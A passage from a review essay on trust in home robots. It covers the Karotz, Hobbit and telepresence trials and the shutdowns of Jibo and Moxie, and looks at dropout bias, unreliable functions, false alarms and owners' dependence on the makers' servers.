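| 2 weeks after | 18 | 86% |
| 1 month after | 17 | 81% |
| 2 months after | 13 | 62% |
| 6 months after | 7 | 33% |

A little algebra separates the two explanations. Suppose that a share $p$ of the participants stay to the end. They rate the robot $S_1$ early on and $S_2$ at the end, while those who will later leave rate it $L_1$ early on. The average then changes by

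$$S_2 - \left[pS_1 + (1-p)L_1\right] = (S_2 - S_1) + (1-p)(S_1 - L_1)$$

The first term on the right is a real change of opinion among the people who stay, which is what mere exposure predicts. The second term arises only because people who had liked the robot less leave. With invented ratings, suppose seven of 21 people rate the robot 5 throughout and the other 14 rate it 3 before leaving. The average rises from about 3.7 to 5, though nobody's opinion has changed.

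Several pieces of evidence suggest that the second term was large. De Graaf and colleagues observe that by the two-month interviews the "rejecters" had left and the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits. Six of the 21 interviewees left between the second month and the sixth, after plenty of exposure to the robot. In the Swiss Roomba study, people who had given up the robot still rated it, and its average usefulness rating was still falling at six months. That continued fall is what one would expect if late recoveries depend on who is left to give a rating, though the comparison is only suggestive because a vacuum and a talking rabbit are so different.

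Dropout may not explain the whole rise. The researchers were clearly aware of the problem, since they cite a statistical method for studies that lose participants, which allows separate trends for those who leave and those who stay. Interviews also show that some of those who stayed did warm to the robot. However, *Long-term acceptance of social robots in domestic environments* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016), by the same team, states in its opening that the growing presence of robots in everyday life does not automatically lead people to accept them.

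Another group at Twente, Gallego Pérez, Lohse and Evers (2014), suspected that frequent visits from researchers explained many of the positive results in long trials. For *Acceptability of a home companion robot*, they left a robot with one man for three weeks without visiting daily, and he found it hard to keep up the repetitive breathing exercises it offered. Visits are a less convincing explanation for the Karotz results, because the researchers scheduled no interviews between the second month and the sixth, when people would have had to keep using the robot without that encouragement. Participants could still have given slightly higher final ratings out of politeness to an interviewer who had provided a free robot.

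Dropout probably produced a good part of the rise, and growing familiarity may have produced the rest. An owner who is disappointed in the third week therefore can't count on liking the robot by the sixth month, since many disappointed owners had dropped out by then. Liking a robot because it is familiar also isn't evidence that it is reliable. A family could grow fond of a general-purpose robot that drops plates as often in its sixth month as in its first, and if their trust rose along with their affection, that trust would become less well calibrated.

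### Six phases of living with a robot

De Graaf and colleagues used the 97 interviews to test a framework that divides life with a new household technology into six phases. They based it on two sociological theories, of how innovations spread and of how people make a technology part of their home, and on earlier home studies, including the one in Atlanta with its four stages. The phases can overlap, repeat or occur in a different order, and people can drop out during any of them.

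In the **expectation** phase, people want to know what the robot is for and how it works, mainly to reduce their uncertainty. Hesitant people rely more on others' opinions. The participants had never used a robot, so they compared Karotz to devices they knew. One woman thought of it as a sort of media player that might also work as an alarm clock. A 31-year-old man who lived alone hoped it would tell him things he normally looked up on his computer or tablet, so he could stay in his seat. A 22-year-old woman in a student dorm doubted it would make any difference.

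The **encounter** phase begins when people first see the robot and can compare it with what they had imagined. Participants talked most about its possible benefits, such as getting the weather forecast without turning on a computer. A gap between expectation and reality can first appear in this phase, and some people begin to show signs that they will not move on to the next one.

In the **adoption** phase, people try the robot out at home and decide whether to start using it in earnest. During this phase, their explanation for its failures changed. On the first day, people had trouble because they were inexperienced. One woman of 55 had not managed to hear the weather forecast and found it hard to install applications. By the second week, de Graaf and colleagues report, errors occurred mostly because the robot did not work very well. This change matters for trust because a person who blames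 herself for a failure has little reason to trust the robot less. The owner of a general-purpose robot may find it harder to tell whether she or the robot caused a failure. If it puts a wool jumper in a hot wash, she may not know whether she gave a poor instruction or the robot misunderstood a good one.

People who keep using the robot then enter the **adaptation** phase, in which they fit it to their habits and either confirm or reverse their decision to use it. Participants set the robot to turn on the radio or give the weather forecast at fixed times. Some programmed it to greet them, while others reduced its social features to a minimum. Its noise at night annoyed the 31-year-old man until he learned how to silence it.

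People enter the **integration** phase when they form a routine that depends on the robot. By two months, a 24-year-old man was using it as a radio and an occasional alarm clock, "the same things again and again". The novelty had worn off, and people paid the robot much less attention. A mother of young children said it attracted a lot of notice at first, but "you are not fully conscious of him anymore".

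In the **identification** phase, people are attached to the robot as a personal possession and use it to show others something about who they are. A 24-year-old woman living with her family came closest to this. Two weeks after the robot arrived, she described a function that hadn't worked until she tried it in the same menu as the rubbish reminder. At one month, she liked that "he reminds us of things" and that he said funny things. At six months, she compared him to a pet and called him part of the family.

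The researchers divided the interviews into passages and coded the experiences that people described, 1,663 in all. The most common ones at each point show that people moved from imagining the robot to exploring it and then to taking it for granted.

| Phase | Time | Most common experiences, as a share of all those coded |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before | Imagining use 36%, preparing 14%, seeking information 13% |
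| Encounter | Day of introduction | Seeing benefits 19%, imagining use 15%, exploring 13% |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | Exploring 21%, discussing it with others 13%, seeking information 10% |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | Exploring 15%, getting used to it 13%, personalising it 11% |
| Integration | 2 months after | Getting used to it 21%, making it part of daily life 13%, personalising it 11% |
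| Identification | 6 months after | Getting used to it 22%, seeing benefits 11%, making it part of daily life 10%, discussing it with others 10% |

De Graaf and colleagues conclude that the framework holds, but their study design made this conclusion likely. They scheduled each round of interviews for when they expected a phase to begin, asked some questions specific to that phase, and developed their codes partly from the descriptions of the phases. People asked at two months whether they use the robot at regular times will naturally talk about routines. Agreement between the two coders was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this shows only that they applied the codes similarly.

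The last phase, identification, has the least support. At six months, about 55% of the coded experiences were still linked to adaptation and integration, and only about 26% to identification. The researchers accept that their participants had not fully reached this phase. In theory, people in it also look for information that confirms their choice and become more willing to overlook a product's faults. That would be worrying if the robot handled knives or hot pans, but confirmation rounded to 0% of the coded experiences at every point. The idea that attached owners excuse faults therefore has no more support here than in the interviews with Roomba enthusiasts.

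The scheme also had no code for disappointment, annoyance or distrust, because the researchers covered non-use in a separate paper. The later phases describe only the people who remained, seven by the end. The framework is useful for describing how living with a robot goes when it goes well, but it cannot predict how likely a household is to get through all six phases.

Karotz stopped being a novelty after about two months, as the Roomba did in Atlanta, but most participants had not settled into sustained use by then. De Graaf and colleagues therefore treat the end of novelty and the formation of habits as separate processes. They cite a study of everyday behaviours in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee. In another study they cite, smartphone users had reached sustained use after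 four weeks. How often and how intensively people use a device probably matters more than how long they have owned it.

Using a general-purpose robot could thus become a habit for the dishes, which it does every evening, long before it does for the windows, which it does twice a year. But people stopped noticing Karotz because it was always there, and an owner could likewise stop noticing a robot that is always in the kitchen, even while it does a chore it has attempted only twice. Such inattention was harmless with a talking rabbit, but the owner of a robot that can break or burn things would have to deliberately watch it do unfamiliar chores.

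### Why people gave the robot up

Of the 21 people interviewed at the start, three had left the study by the second week, one more by the end of the first month, four more by the second month and another six by the sixth. De Graaf and colleagues say that some participants stopped using the robot before the end, so the 14 who left probably include most of the interviewees who abandoned it. Some of the 14 may have still used the robot but tired of interviews. Still, the losses were heavy for a study whose participants had volunteered, paid nothing and could keep the robot if they completed it. By comparison, only two of the nine Swiss households had completely stopped using their Roombas at six months.

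De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused the robot or later abandoned it. They conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and relevant to their needs for them to keep using it. In the 2018 paper, they add predictability to the requirements for adoption and better social behaviour to those for continued use. These are recommendations to designers, based on the reasons people gave. They imply that people who rejected the robot early mostly found it dull, awkward or unpredictable, while those who stopped later had learned to operate it but no longer found it useful.

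In interviews, participants described both kinds of trouble, though some of them put up with it. Early on, they struggled to install applications, found that some did not work, and had to silence the robot at night. Months later, they more often complained that it had nothing new to offer. A 22-year-old in a student dorm, one of the seven who stayed to the end, said that she had seen most of the programs and that the robot was "more like a toy", which at some point becomes boring.

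Some people refuse a robot before they have any experience of it. In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Living with robots*, de Graaf found that people were more willing to accept a social robot if they thought they had the skills to use it, expected it to be enjoyable and to raise their status, and had fewer concerns about privacy. When imagining a robot, they also preferred one that behaved less sociably. Usefulness was a requirement throughout. This helps explain why companion robots are hard to introduce, since their makers advertise the sociability that many people say beforehand they do not want.

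Some changed their minds about that after living with a robot. At six months, most of the remaining Karotz users valued its company more than its practical functions, and one woman said she would regret no longer having "him". This can fit with the conclusion that people keep using a robot because it is relevant to their needs, since company may be the need a companion robot serves. The seven who remained may also have been unusually open to a sociable robot from the beginning. De Graaf found that some users came to acknowledge a kind of relationship with their robot while others did not appreciate its social behaviour, and the second group may well have been quicker to leave.

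Disappointment, lost usefulness and distrust are different reasons people may stop using a robot. Disappointment depends on what the person expected, as the Swiss households that gave up their Roombas suggest. It tends to come early, because people notice the gap between their expectations and what the robot does as soon as they use it. More modest advertising or a trial at a friend's house could prevent some of it without any change to the robot.

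A robot can stop being useful even if it still works as well as it did on the first day. Karotz competed with phones, tablets and radios that were already in the home, and de Graaf and colleagues judge that most robots of the time added less than such devices did. Someone could trust Karotz to read out the right weather forecast and still check her phone because it was in her hand. Showing her that the robot is reliable would not make her use it again, because she already trusts it but has no reason to rely on it.

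People can distrust a robot's abilities or the people behind it. Distrust is not among the main lessons that de Graaf and colleagues draw from people's reasons for non-use, although their call for predictable robots comes close. People had few occasions to distrust Karotz's abilities, since so little depended on them, but they could still distrust its camera and internet connection. *Dutch people not in favour of humanoid robots*, a University of Twente article about de Graaf's research, reports that Dutch people would first need convincing that social robots are useful and do not compromise their privacy. Anyone strongly opposed to a connected camera in the living room would probably not have volunteered for the study, so it is likely to understate how often distrust keeps robots out of homes.

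The balance between these causes would probably be different for a general-purpose robot. The alternative to using it is doing the chore herself, not picking up her phone, and new chores could keep the robot useful to its owner after the novelty has gone. But each chore is also a chance to disappoint her, and its mistakes do more harm than a missed weather forecast. The owner might also abandon it one task at a time, which hardly made sense for the Roomba. If she stops giving it the laundry, a usage log would look the same whether the robot folds too slowly or has scorched a shirt. Faster folding might persuade her to use it again in the first case. In the second, she would need evidence that it no longer scorches clothes, which she can get only by letting it try again, perhaps on old towels while she watches.

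## Care and telepresence robots living with older adults

Care robots for older people have jobs such as clearing tripping hazards from the floor or calling for help after a fall. Failure at these jobs is more serious than it was with Karotz, where most users risked little more than a missed bus. A European research project built Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, to help older people live alone. People could use or ignore each of its 17 functions, so its trials show better than those of a vacuum or Karotz how trust in one robot can differ from task to task.

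### Hobbit in 18 homes

*Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes trials that ran in Austria, Sweden and Greece from April to August 2015. The 18 participants, 16 of them women, were aged 75 to 90 and lived alone. All had fallen in the previous two years or worried about falling, and all had at least moderate trouble with mobility, sight or hearing. Each had a robot for about three weeks and chose how and when to use it.

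Hobbit was 125 centimetres tall, roughly the height of a seated person. People gave it commands by touchscreen, voice or gesture, or pressed call buttons around the home. It could carry things on a tray, follow a person from room to room and pick up an object the user pointed to on the floor. It could also learn what an object looked like to fetch it later. It gave reminders, made phone calls, played music and games, and led fitness exercises. It patrolled the home to check on the user, and started an emergency call if it detected someone lying on the floor.

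The researchers turned down homes with stairs, free-roaming pets or carpets that nobody could remove. In the homes they accepted, they took up carpets, cleared cables and laid ramps over thresholds. Hobbit's results therefore come from homes that suited it unusually well. The trial also lasted only three weeks, much less than the two months that Roomba households needed to settle into a routine, so participants were still judging a new robot.

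### The functions people kept and the ones they gave up

Bajones counted the days on which each function worked, partly worked or failed. The robots were in use for 268 days in all, not counting 31 days of introduction and 75 days when they were switched off. The 18 participants also said how often they had used each function and whether it had worked well.

| Function | Days fully working (of 268) | Days not working | People who used it often (of 18) | Said it worked well | Said it worked badly |
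|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come when called | 192 | 28 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Go and recharge | 186 | 29 | 17 | 16 | 2 |
| Go to a place | 183 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Take a break | 229 | 24 | 13 | 14 | 0 |
| Come closer | 209 | 23 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Entertainment (audio, games, fitness) | 179–235 | 18–49 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Reminders | 18 | 103 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 167 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Telephone | 189 | 41 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
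| Learn an object | 28 | 29 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Bring an object | 0 | 164 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Follow me | 40 | 197 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency call | 155 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

More than half of the participants often used the first six functions, each of which worked fully on at least two thirds of the days. They made much less use of the functions for handling objects or following people, which rarely worked. Trust, or at least reliance, therefore varied by task. People who found that Hobbit could not pick up their glasses still sent it to the kitchen and listened to music on it. However, most of the popular commands only moved or parked the robot, and people needed them to use anything else. Entertainment was the only popular function that people used for its own sake, and most participants saw Hobbit more as a toy than as something that would help them stay at home longer.

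Reliability doesn't fully explain which functions people kept using. Reminders worked fully on only 18 days, yet eight people used them often, perhaps because reminders still help on the days they work. The telephone worked on most days, but only two people used it often, presumably because most already had a mobile phone.

People could also value a function they had learned not to rely on. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016), in *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, report that participants most valued the robot's function for picking things up from the floor and would have wanted it if it had worked. It worked without difficulty on 18% of days by their count, and on 5% by the count in the table. Low use of such a function shows that people gave up on the robot's performance, not that they had no need for the help.

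### What people did when Hobbit failed

Many of them tried again. The logs from all the homes record 592 attempts to have Hobbit pick something up, of which 543 (92%) were cancelled, compared with 51% of attempts to call the robot. Some cancellations happened only because the user gave another command too soon or the robot interrupted itself, but these causes probably do not explain the whole difference. One Austrian participant made 272 of the pickup attempts, of which 250 were cancelled. The same person asked Hobbit 36 times to bring an object, although the logs show no attempt to teach it one. The touchscreen offered the fetching command even when the robot had not learned any objects.

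Speech recognition failed most of the time for most participants. When voice commands or gestures failed, people switched to the touchscreen and call buttons. Almost all said they had mainly used these, though many would have preferred to talk. They stopped trusting voice commands but kept using the robot for the same tasks.

Each participant in the Hobbit study had the phone number of one contact person, who was available at any hour and could send a technician if necessary. Many said that frequent contact with the research team had made them confident enough to try the robot. Some of their apparent trust in Hobbit may therefore have been trust in the contact person.

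Like Karotz users at first, some participants could not tell whether they or the robot had caused a failure. With Hobbit the problem was harder because one function could affect another. Participants complained that reminders never came, but they often used the "break" command, which could suppress them. Bajones attributes most reports of missing reminders and patrols to users not understanding such connections. A participant might then distrust the reminders when the real problem was that nobody had made clear what "break" did. The same confusion could easily arise with a general-purpose robot if, for example, its owner paused it before taking a nap without realizing that it would then not turn off the oven.

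People also stopped the robot when it was working as intended. When it left its charging station on its own, they did not always know what it was about to do, so they cancelled the action and lost its benefit. Vincze and colleagues concluded that the robot needed a physical cancel button, ideally one that people could press from a distance.

It is harder to tell from the data whether people stopped using a function altogether. The logs show pick-up attempts in 15 homes, but only 11 people said they had used the function often or sometimes, so a few may have tried it, given up and not counted this as use. It is also unclear how many participants would have abandoned the whole robot outside a trial, since many felt obliged to try it every day because they were taking part in one. When Hobbit left, they missed its presence for a day, but most were happy to put their carpets and furniture back.

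### How their ratings changed

Participants filled in questionnaires before the trial, around day 11, at the end and a week afterwards. The table gives the median score for the 16 people whose data were complete enough.

| Measure | Before | Day 11 | Day 21 | One week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots (maximum 30) | 13 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Negative attitude to robots' social influence (maximum 25) | 14 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 15 |
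| Negative attitude to emotions in dealing with robots (maximum 15) | 9 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Concern about falling at home (7 to 28) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Confidence in coping with problems (10 to 40) | 31 | 30.5 | 31 | 30 |

Only attitudes to emotions changed by more than chance would easily explain. Ten of the 16 people became more negative on this measure and two became more positive. Bajones takes this as a sign that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety. Living with Hobbit did not reduce people's fear of falling, although the project aimed to make them feel safer.

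In interviews, all but one participant thought Hobbit was safe to have in the house, but none felt safer because of it. A single question about safety could miss this difference. The one exception had watched the robot drive around after it had been sent to rest, and pointed out that a person lying on the floor could not reach its emergency button. In a survey of 113 older people before the trials, 86% had agreed that they would feel safe because a robot could call for help. These answers were mostly expectations about an imagined robot, and the 18 people who lived with a real one did not confirm them.

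Perceived usefulness followed a similar course. Before the trial, participants expected that they and the robot would support each other. By day 11 they tended to disagree that it often supported them, though they still agreed that they often supported it. None felt that Hobbit had helped with a situation they would have struggled to manage alone. The questionnaire also included items on reliability, but Bajones does not give separate scores for them. In interviews, participants described the robot as unreliable and underdeveloped, but most still believed that robots would be helpful in the future. *A Review on the Use of Mobile Service Robots in Elderly Care* (2022) reports a similar outcome after a month with another care robot, Kompaï, which older users found amusing but had little intention of using.

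The researchers also tested whether a more sociable manner would help. After day 11, without telling participants, they switched Hobbit to a mode in which it used the person's name, started more interactions and offered to return favours. People liked hearing their names, but the offers of favours annoyed them so much that the team cut these back during the trials. The switch did not change ratings of attachment or mutual support, though so many functions were failing that participants may have paid little attention to the robot's manner.

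### Seven months with a telepresence robot

A telepresence robot is a video-call screen on wheels that someone elsewhere can drive. *Temporal Progression of Four Older Adults through Technology Acceptance Phases* (Baggett, Simecek and colleagues, 2024) followed four Americans aged 63 to 84 who each had one at home for seven months. Every month, a relative or friend joined each participant through the robot for an activity such as cooking or a board game, and a researcher then interviewed the participant. Between these sessions, participants could use the robot as they liked.

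The researchers sorted what people said into the six phases of the framework from the Karotz study, and added non-use as a seventh. The phases did not come in order. Comments typical of the last phase, in which people regard a robot as their own and have firm views about it, peaked between the third and fifth months in all four cases. Comments about a settled routine, which the framework places earlier, peaked in the fifth or sixth. People also went back to forming expectations after months of use, when they discovered something new the robot could do.

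Some of this movement may come from the method. The researchers did not design the interview questions around the phases, and the last phase had eight categories of comment while others had as few as one. They also placed a person in a phase when comments of that type peaked, even if other types were more common that month. The individual histories are therefore more informative than the percentages.

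Jessica, who was 75, had hoped for something like a tablet that would follow her around the kitchen with her recipes. Within an hour of the robot's arrival, she saw no use for it. She had trouble operating it and came to believe that the researchers had deliberately denied her access when they weren't there, much as the woman in Atlanta had thought her Roomba was rigged. The team could not persuade her otherwise. By the third month, most of her comments were about not using the robot. In the fifth, she talked more about its good and bad points, and from the sixth she was firmly against it again. She enjoyed a regular book club with her friend through the robot, but only during the monthly sessions. She kept attending these for the payment, so a usage log would have recorded use every month until the end.

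Two of the others, Sasha and Kelly, said they would like to keep their robots. Sasha, aged 63, named hers Bob, called it part of the family and was sad to see it go, though she also found it "scary when it moves". She used it less when she had to work more, so her lower use did not mean she trusted it less.

David, who was 84, had a different problem. His niece appeared on the robot one day without warning, when he was not presentable. She had the login for his account, so she could connect whenever she pleased, whereas a guest would have needed a code that expired after 24 hours. They solved the immediate problem by agreeing on acceptable visiting times, without changing the robot. David kept using it, but he now saw it as a disadvantage that people could turn it on him. Although the robot had worked properly, he had to reconsider how far he could trust the people who had access to it.

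### When refusing the robot is costly

Hobbit's participants could refuse its help fairly easily, because they had managed without it before and would have to again in three weeks. But someone who cannot bend down and has no visitors for days may ask a robot to pick up her glasses ten times, even though it usually fails, because otherwise they stay on the floor. The number of requests reflects her need for help much more than her trust in the robot. The trial in which one person made 272 attempts may include some reliance of this kind, but there is no way to confirm this from the logs.

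Vincze and colleagues focused the design of the Hobbit robot on falls because they regard these as the main reason older people move into care. A person who thinks the robot is her only alternative to a care home has a strong reason to accept it and keep quiet about its faults, so high acceptance among such people would be poor evidence of trust. No study of Hobbit or the telepresence robot tested this, because the participants were volunteers who could go back to living without the robot.

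Dependence also makes it harder to check the robot. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on trials of voice assistants in the homes of people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia. In one trial, seven people and their care partners spent 20 weeks using an assistant that reminded them to take medication. Some thought they had already taken the pill and asked the assistant whether it was sure they hadn't. It could not explain itself, and about 38% of all interactions came from such misunderstandings. A person who needs the reminder because of memory loss cannot check it against what she remembers doing, so she has to trust it, look in the pillbox or ask someone else. These assistants predated large language models. A current one could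 explain a reminder much better, but the explanation would be no use without information about what was in the pillbox.

### Relatives and carers who decide

Someone other than the older adult often makes the decision about the robot. In the wider voice-assistant trials, with 26 pairs, care partners did most of the setup and took on tasks themselves rather than keep teaching the person with memory loss the commands. Once a function was running, some felt relieved and handed over part of their supervision to the assistant. The care partner then trusts the reminders to be good enough, while the person with memory loss bears the consequences if they are not.

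*Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in Osaka in which researchers placed a small talking robot in older adults' homes after obtaining written consent from both the participants and their adult children. They first tested it for six months with an 88-year-old woman who had Alzheimer's disease, partly because care staff in her building could restart it. They had removed most of the controls so that nobody would need to operate it, and they could monitor and adjust it remotely. In later placements of 7 to 20 weeks, people living alone continued to use the robot. But it also tried to start conversations during the day, so their continued interaction is weaker evidence that they chose to use it than it would be if the robot had waited for a command.

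Nursing home residents have even less say in the decision. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (2025) sets out a plan for robots that patrol at night to look for falls. Staff would set the hours and follow the robot on a live map at the nurses' station. The robots would visit the rooms of frequent fallers twice per round. For about a month before the patrols began, they would play music in the corridors three times a day so that residents would associate them with something pleasant. This may well make residents less afraid, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the robot can detect a fall.

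Relatives, staff and residents may also want different things from the same robot. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* points out that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and that staff may welcome time-saving automation while families want more human contact. A daughter who trusts a robot to watch over her mother may feel able to visit less often. If her mother mainly valued the visits, she could be worse off even if the daughter's trust in the robot is well calibrated. Researchers studying a household's trust in a care robot therefore have to ask each person separately whether they trust it and what they would lose if it failed. The Hobbit team interviewed relatives and friends at the end of the trials, and gave them a website for entering reminders for the older person.

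### False alarms

Hobbit's emergency function shows how such trust can go wrong. During the trials, the robots raised 555 emergency calls and users raised another 94 by button or voice. None was a real emergency, which means there were about two false alarms for every day a robot was in use. Many of the robots' alarms came from the fall detector. Others came during fitness exercises, when the system mistook an arm movement for the emergency gesture. If a person fell once a year and the robot detected it, a relative who received every alarm at that rate would get more than 700 false ones for each real one. The relative could easily start ignoring the alarms and miss the real fall.

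Hobbit's 555 alarms are evidence that it was too sensitive to harmless events, but it could also have been poor at detecting real falls. The trials could not test this because nobody fell. Laboratory tests leave some of the same doubt. *It Is Always on Your Mind* reported in 2013 that developers had mostly tested fall detectors in laboratories and often on younger people, although older people need to know that a detector is reliable before they can feel secure with it.

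Frequent safety prompts can also make people less attentive. Hobbit's participants suggested a short delay before its safety checklist would accept "OK", so that people would think about whether they had turned off the stove instead of pressing it out of habit.

The 2026 work on aged care recommends that researchers report false alarms per day, how long a system takes to recover from a fault and how much work it creates for staff, because staff may disable even a technically capable system if it burdens them. In a care home, somebody is usually on site to check an alarm, but private homes often have long gaps between visits, and relatives do much of the troubleshooting. A daughter may have to drive across town to check a false alarm, so a family could reasonably switch off a detector that nurses would tolerate.

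## Companion robots whose makers shut down or whose purpose ended

People who gave up Karotz chose to do so, but owners of the companion robots Jibo and Moxie had no choice because the robots' makers closed. Luka, another companion robot, kept working after the children it read to no longer needed it. The cases of Jibo, Moxie and Luka help separate an owner's attachment to a robot, meaning affection for it and distress at losing it, from willingness to depend on it.

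### Jibo

Jibo was a talking robot that greeted people by name, leaned in when it answered and purred when someone petted its head. Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics professor at MIT, founded the company in 2012. It raised $3.7 million from the public, and its supporters received their robots in September 2017 after many delays, according to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*. By then Amazon was selling its Echo smart speaker for nearly $700 less than Jibo's list price of $899.

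For *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022) placed a social robot in older adults' homes for one to twelve months. They combined usage logs with a debriefing session after the first month, in which participants explained why they had or hadn't used the robot. The reasons included the robot's persona, its movement, its tendency to start interactions, and whether it met their expectations.

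Some participants also mentioned guilt, a motive that researchers can't identify from usage logs alone. The debriefing came too early to explain changes late in the longest stays, when guilt might have faded or grown.

The home robot Jibo depended on its maker's servers. The company laid off most of its employees in June 2018 and sold its assets that November to the investment firm SQN Venture Partners. SQN kept the servers running, but updates and bug fixes stopped and the servers began to malfunction, as Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart* recounts. In March 2019 some owners found a new menu item called "Goodbye". When they pressed it, the robot announced that its servers would "be turned off soon" and thanked them for having it around.

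The message gave no date. Nearly three months later, The Verge Today reported that Jibo still worked more or less as before and that owners had heard nothing further from SQN or Breazeal. An owner who used the robot for jokes could wait, but anyone who depended on it for something important would have had to arrange a replacement while it was still working.

Owners could not have predicted from Jibo's past performance when its servers would shut down. A robot that answers every morning for a year gives its owner good evidence about its microphone and software, but hardly any about whether somebody will keep paying for its servers. A neighbour's robot gives no warning either, since a server shutdown affects every robot at once. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* reports that three of the most promising makers of social home robots, including Jibo's, failed within about a year.

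### Moxie

Embodied, an American company, released Moxie in 2020 to help children learn social and emotional skills. Autistic children were among its main intended users. The robot was blue and about 30 centimetres tall, and it spoke in the voice of a boy of about eight. By 2025 it had reached tens of thousands of American families, according to *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

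Embodied also collected evidence that the robot helped. In the company's *The Science Behind Moxie*, parents in 51 families filled in standard assessments of their child's social skills a month before Moxie arrived, just before it arrived, and after a month with it. The first two assessments give some idea of how much scores change without the robot. But Embodied's own occupational therapist scored the results, and a month is too short to show whether any gains lasted.

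In December 2024 Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, told customers that it was closing because a vital funding round had failed. The company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, and said it could not refund the $799 price, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* mentions a possible exception for people who had ordered in the previous 30 days. Moxie conversed using a large language model on remote servers, which the company could no longer afford. Without the servers, the robot did not have even a limited standby mode, according to AppleInsider.

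Parents then had to explain a business failure to children who were losing a friend. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a video in which a father tells his daughter that the company ran out of money, and that somebody might buy it and make the robot work again. He says she should play with Moxie as much as she can for now. Longreads (2026) reports that other parents wrote online that their child was devastated, or that they hoped to have a few days to say goodbye. Embodied sent parents a letter meant to help them explain the shutdown, but Yang and colleagues dismiss the letter as lip service.

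The videos show that some children were deeply upset, but they don't show how many. Yang and colleagues searched three social media platforms in August 2025 and found only 11 different videos directly about the shutdown. Families who had stopped using their Moxie had little reason to film, so the videos probably show mostly the robot's most attached users.

Yang and colleagues edited four of those videos into a four-minute film, showed it to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. People named the company most often, but also blamed parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue. Opponents cited the costs of running a business and the risk of unhealthy dependence on the robot. The most common design suggestion was to let the robot perform basic functions offline. The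 participants judged the shutdown after watching children cry, and parents who had owned a Moxie may see it differently.

Embodied offered a rescue project, OpenMoxie, but Yang and colleagues criticise it for coming at the last minute, requiring considerable technical skill and providing little support. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied the company's messages and users' reactions and also concluded that the technical and emotional burden had shifted to parents. Whether a Moxie still talks today therefore probably depends on whether someone in the household could get the replacement software running.

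Moxie shows why an owner who depends on a company's servers has to consider its finances as well as its intentions. An honest, well-meaning maker can still run out of money. The consequences could be worse with a general-purpose robot. If its abilities depend on the maker's servers, a closure could end the laundry, the dishes and the vacuuming on the same day, including chores that an older owner can no longer do herself. She could partly test for this by turning off the Wi-Fi for an evening and seeing which chores the robot can still do, though it might need the servers for occasional checks or updates.

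### Luka, four years later

Luka is a 24-centimetre robot that recognises picture books with its camera and reads them aloud. In 2021, researchers followed 20 families in the Toronto area who had recently bought one for a child aged three to six. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of the families again in the spring of 2025. The children were now seven to ten and had outgrown the reading lessons, but 18 of the 19 families still had the robot.

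Most of the families no longer used Luka much. They reported that use dropped sharply after the first year and then stayed low. Ten families still had Luka tell stories or entertain people occasionally, often for a younger sibling, and one used it to remind the children of their chores. Others mainly kept it on display, and eleven families valued it as a keepsake or a symbol of the child's progress. One parent said that throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift".

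The children knew that Luka was a machine, but many still cared about it. Lucas, who was nine, compared it to a little brother and said he would be sad if it were gone. When Ethan, also nine, found that its battery had run down, he exclaimed, "He's dead! We killed him!" His family plugged it in and has kept it charged since. Emma, who was eight, said, "I'm the teacher now and Luka is my student sometimes." Parents grew attached too, and one father admitted that he was the one who had argued against giving it away.

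The remaining family gave Luka to a younger cousin after moving to a smaller flat. The daughter had stopped using it by the age of seven, and her mother thought she had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. Zhao and McEwen take this as a sign that attachment helped keep the robot in the other homes. That is plausible, but it rests on one contrasting case. The paper's labels are also inconsistent, because Family 15 appears both as the family that gave the robot away and as one that displays it under a handmade name plaque.

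Keeping a small robot on a shelf may also be a weak test of attachment, because it takes little space and almost no money. A family that had grown fond of a full-sized general-purpose robot would have to give up floor space to keep it, and perhaps pay for repairs. Luka's owners had another advantage over Moxie's, because none of their robots had broken down completely and the basic functions worked without the maker's servers. One family said that the robot felt "cut off" when software updates ended, but was relieved that it still worked.

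### When a child confides in a robot

People can keep Luka as a souvenir without trusting it, because they don't depend on it to do anything. Ethan's distress shows how much he cared about the robot, but not how accurately it had read to him. The girl who gave hers away may have trusted its reading as much as any of the other children trusted theirs. Zhao and McEwen did not measure trust, so their study cannot show whether the most loved robots were also the most reliable.

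The difference matters more when a child confides in a robot. A girl who tells one every night that her classmates tease her may want company, advice or both, and the robot can be good at one and bad at the other. Ella, an eight-year-old in the Luka study who was anxious about the dark, took the robot to her room for stories or soft music because it made her feel "like someone's there". Her trust in it for company was reasonable, since it only had to be there and keep playing. If a child also follows a robot's advice, she needs it to understand her and answer sensibly.

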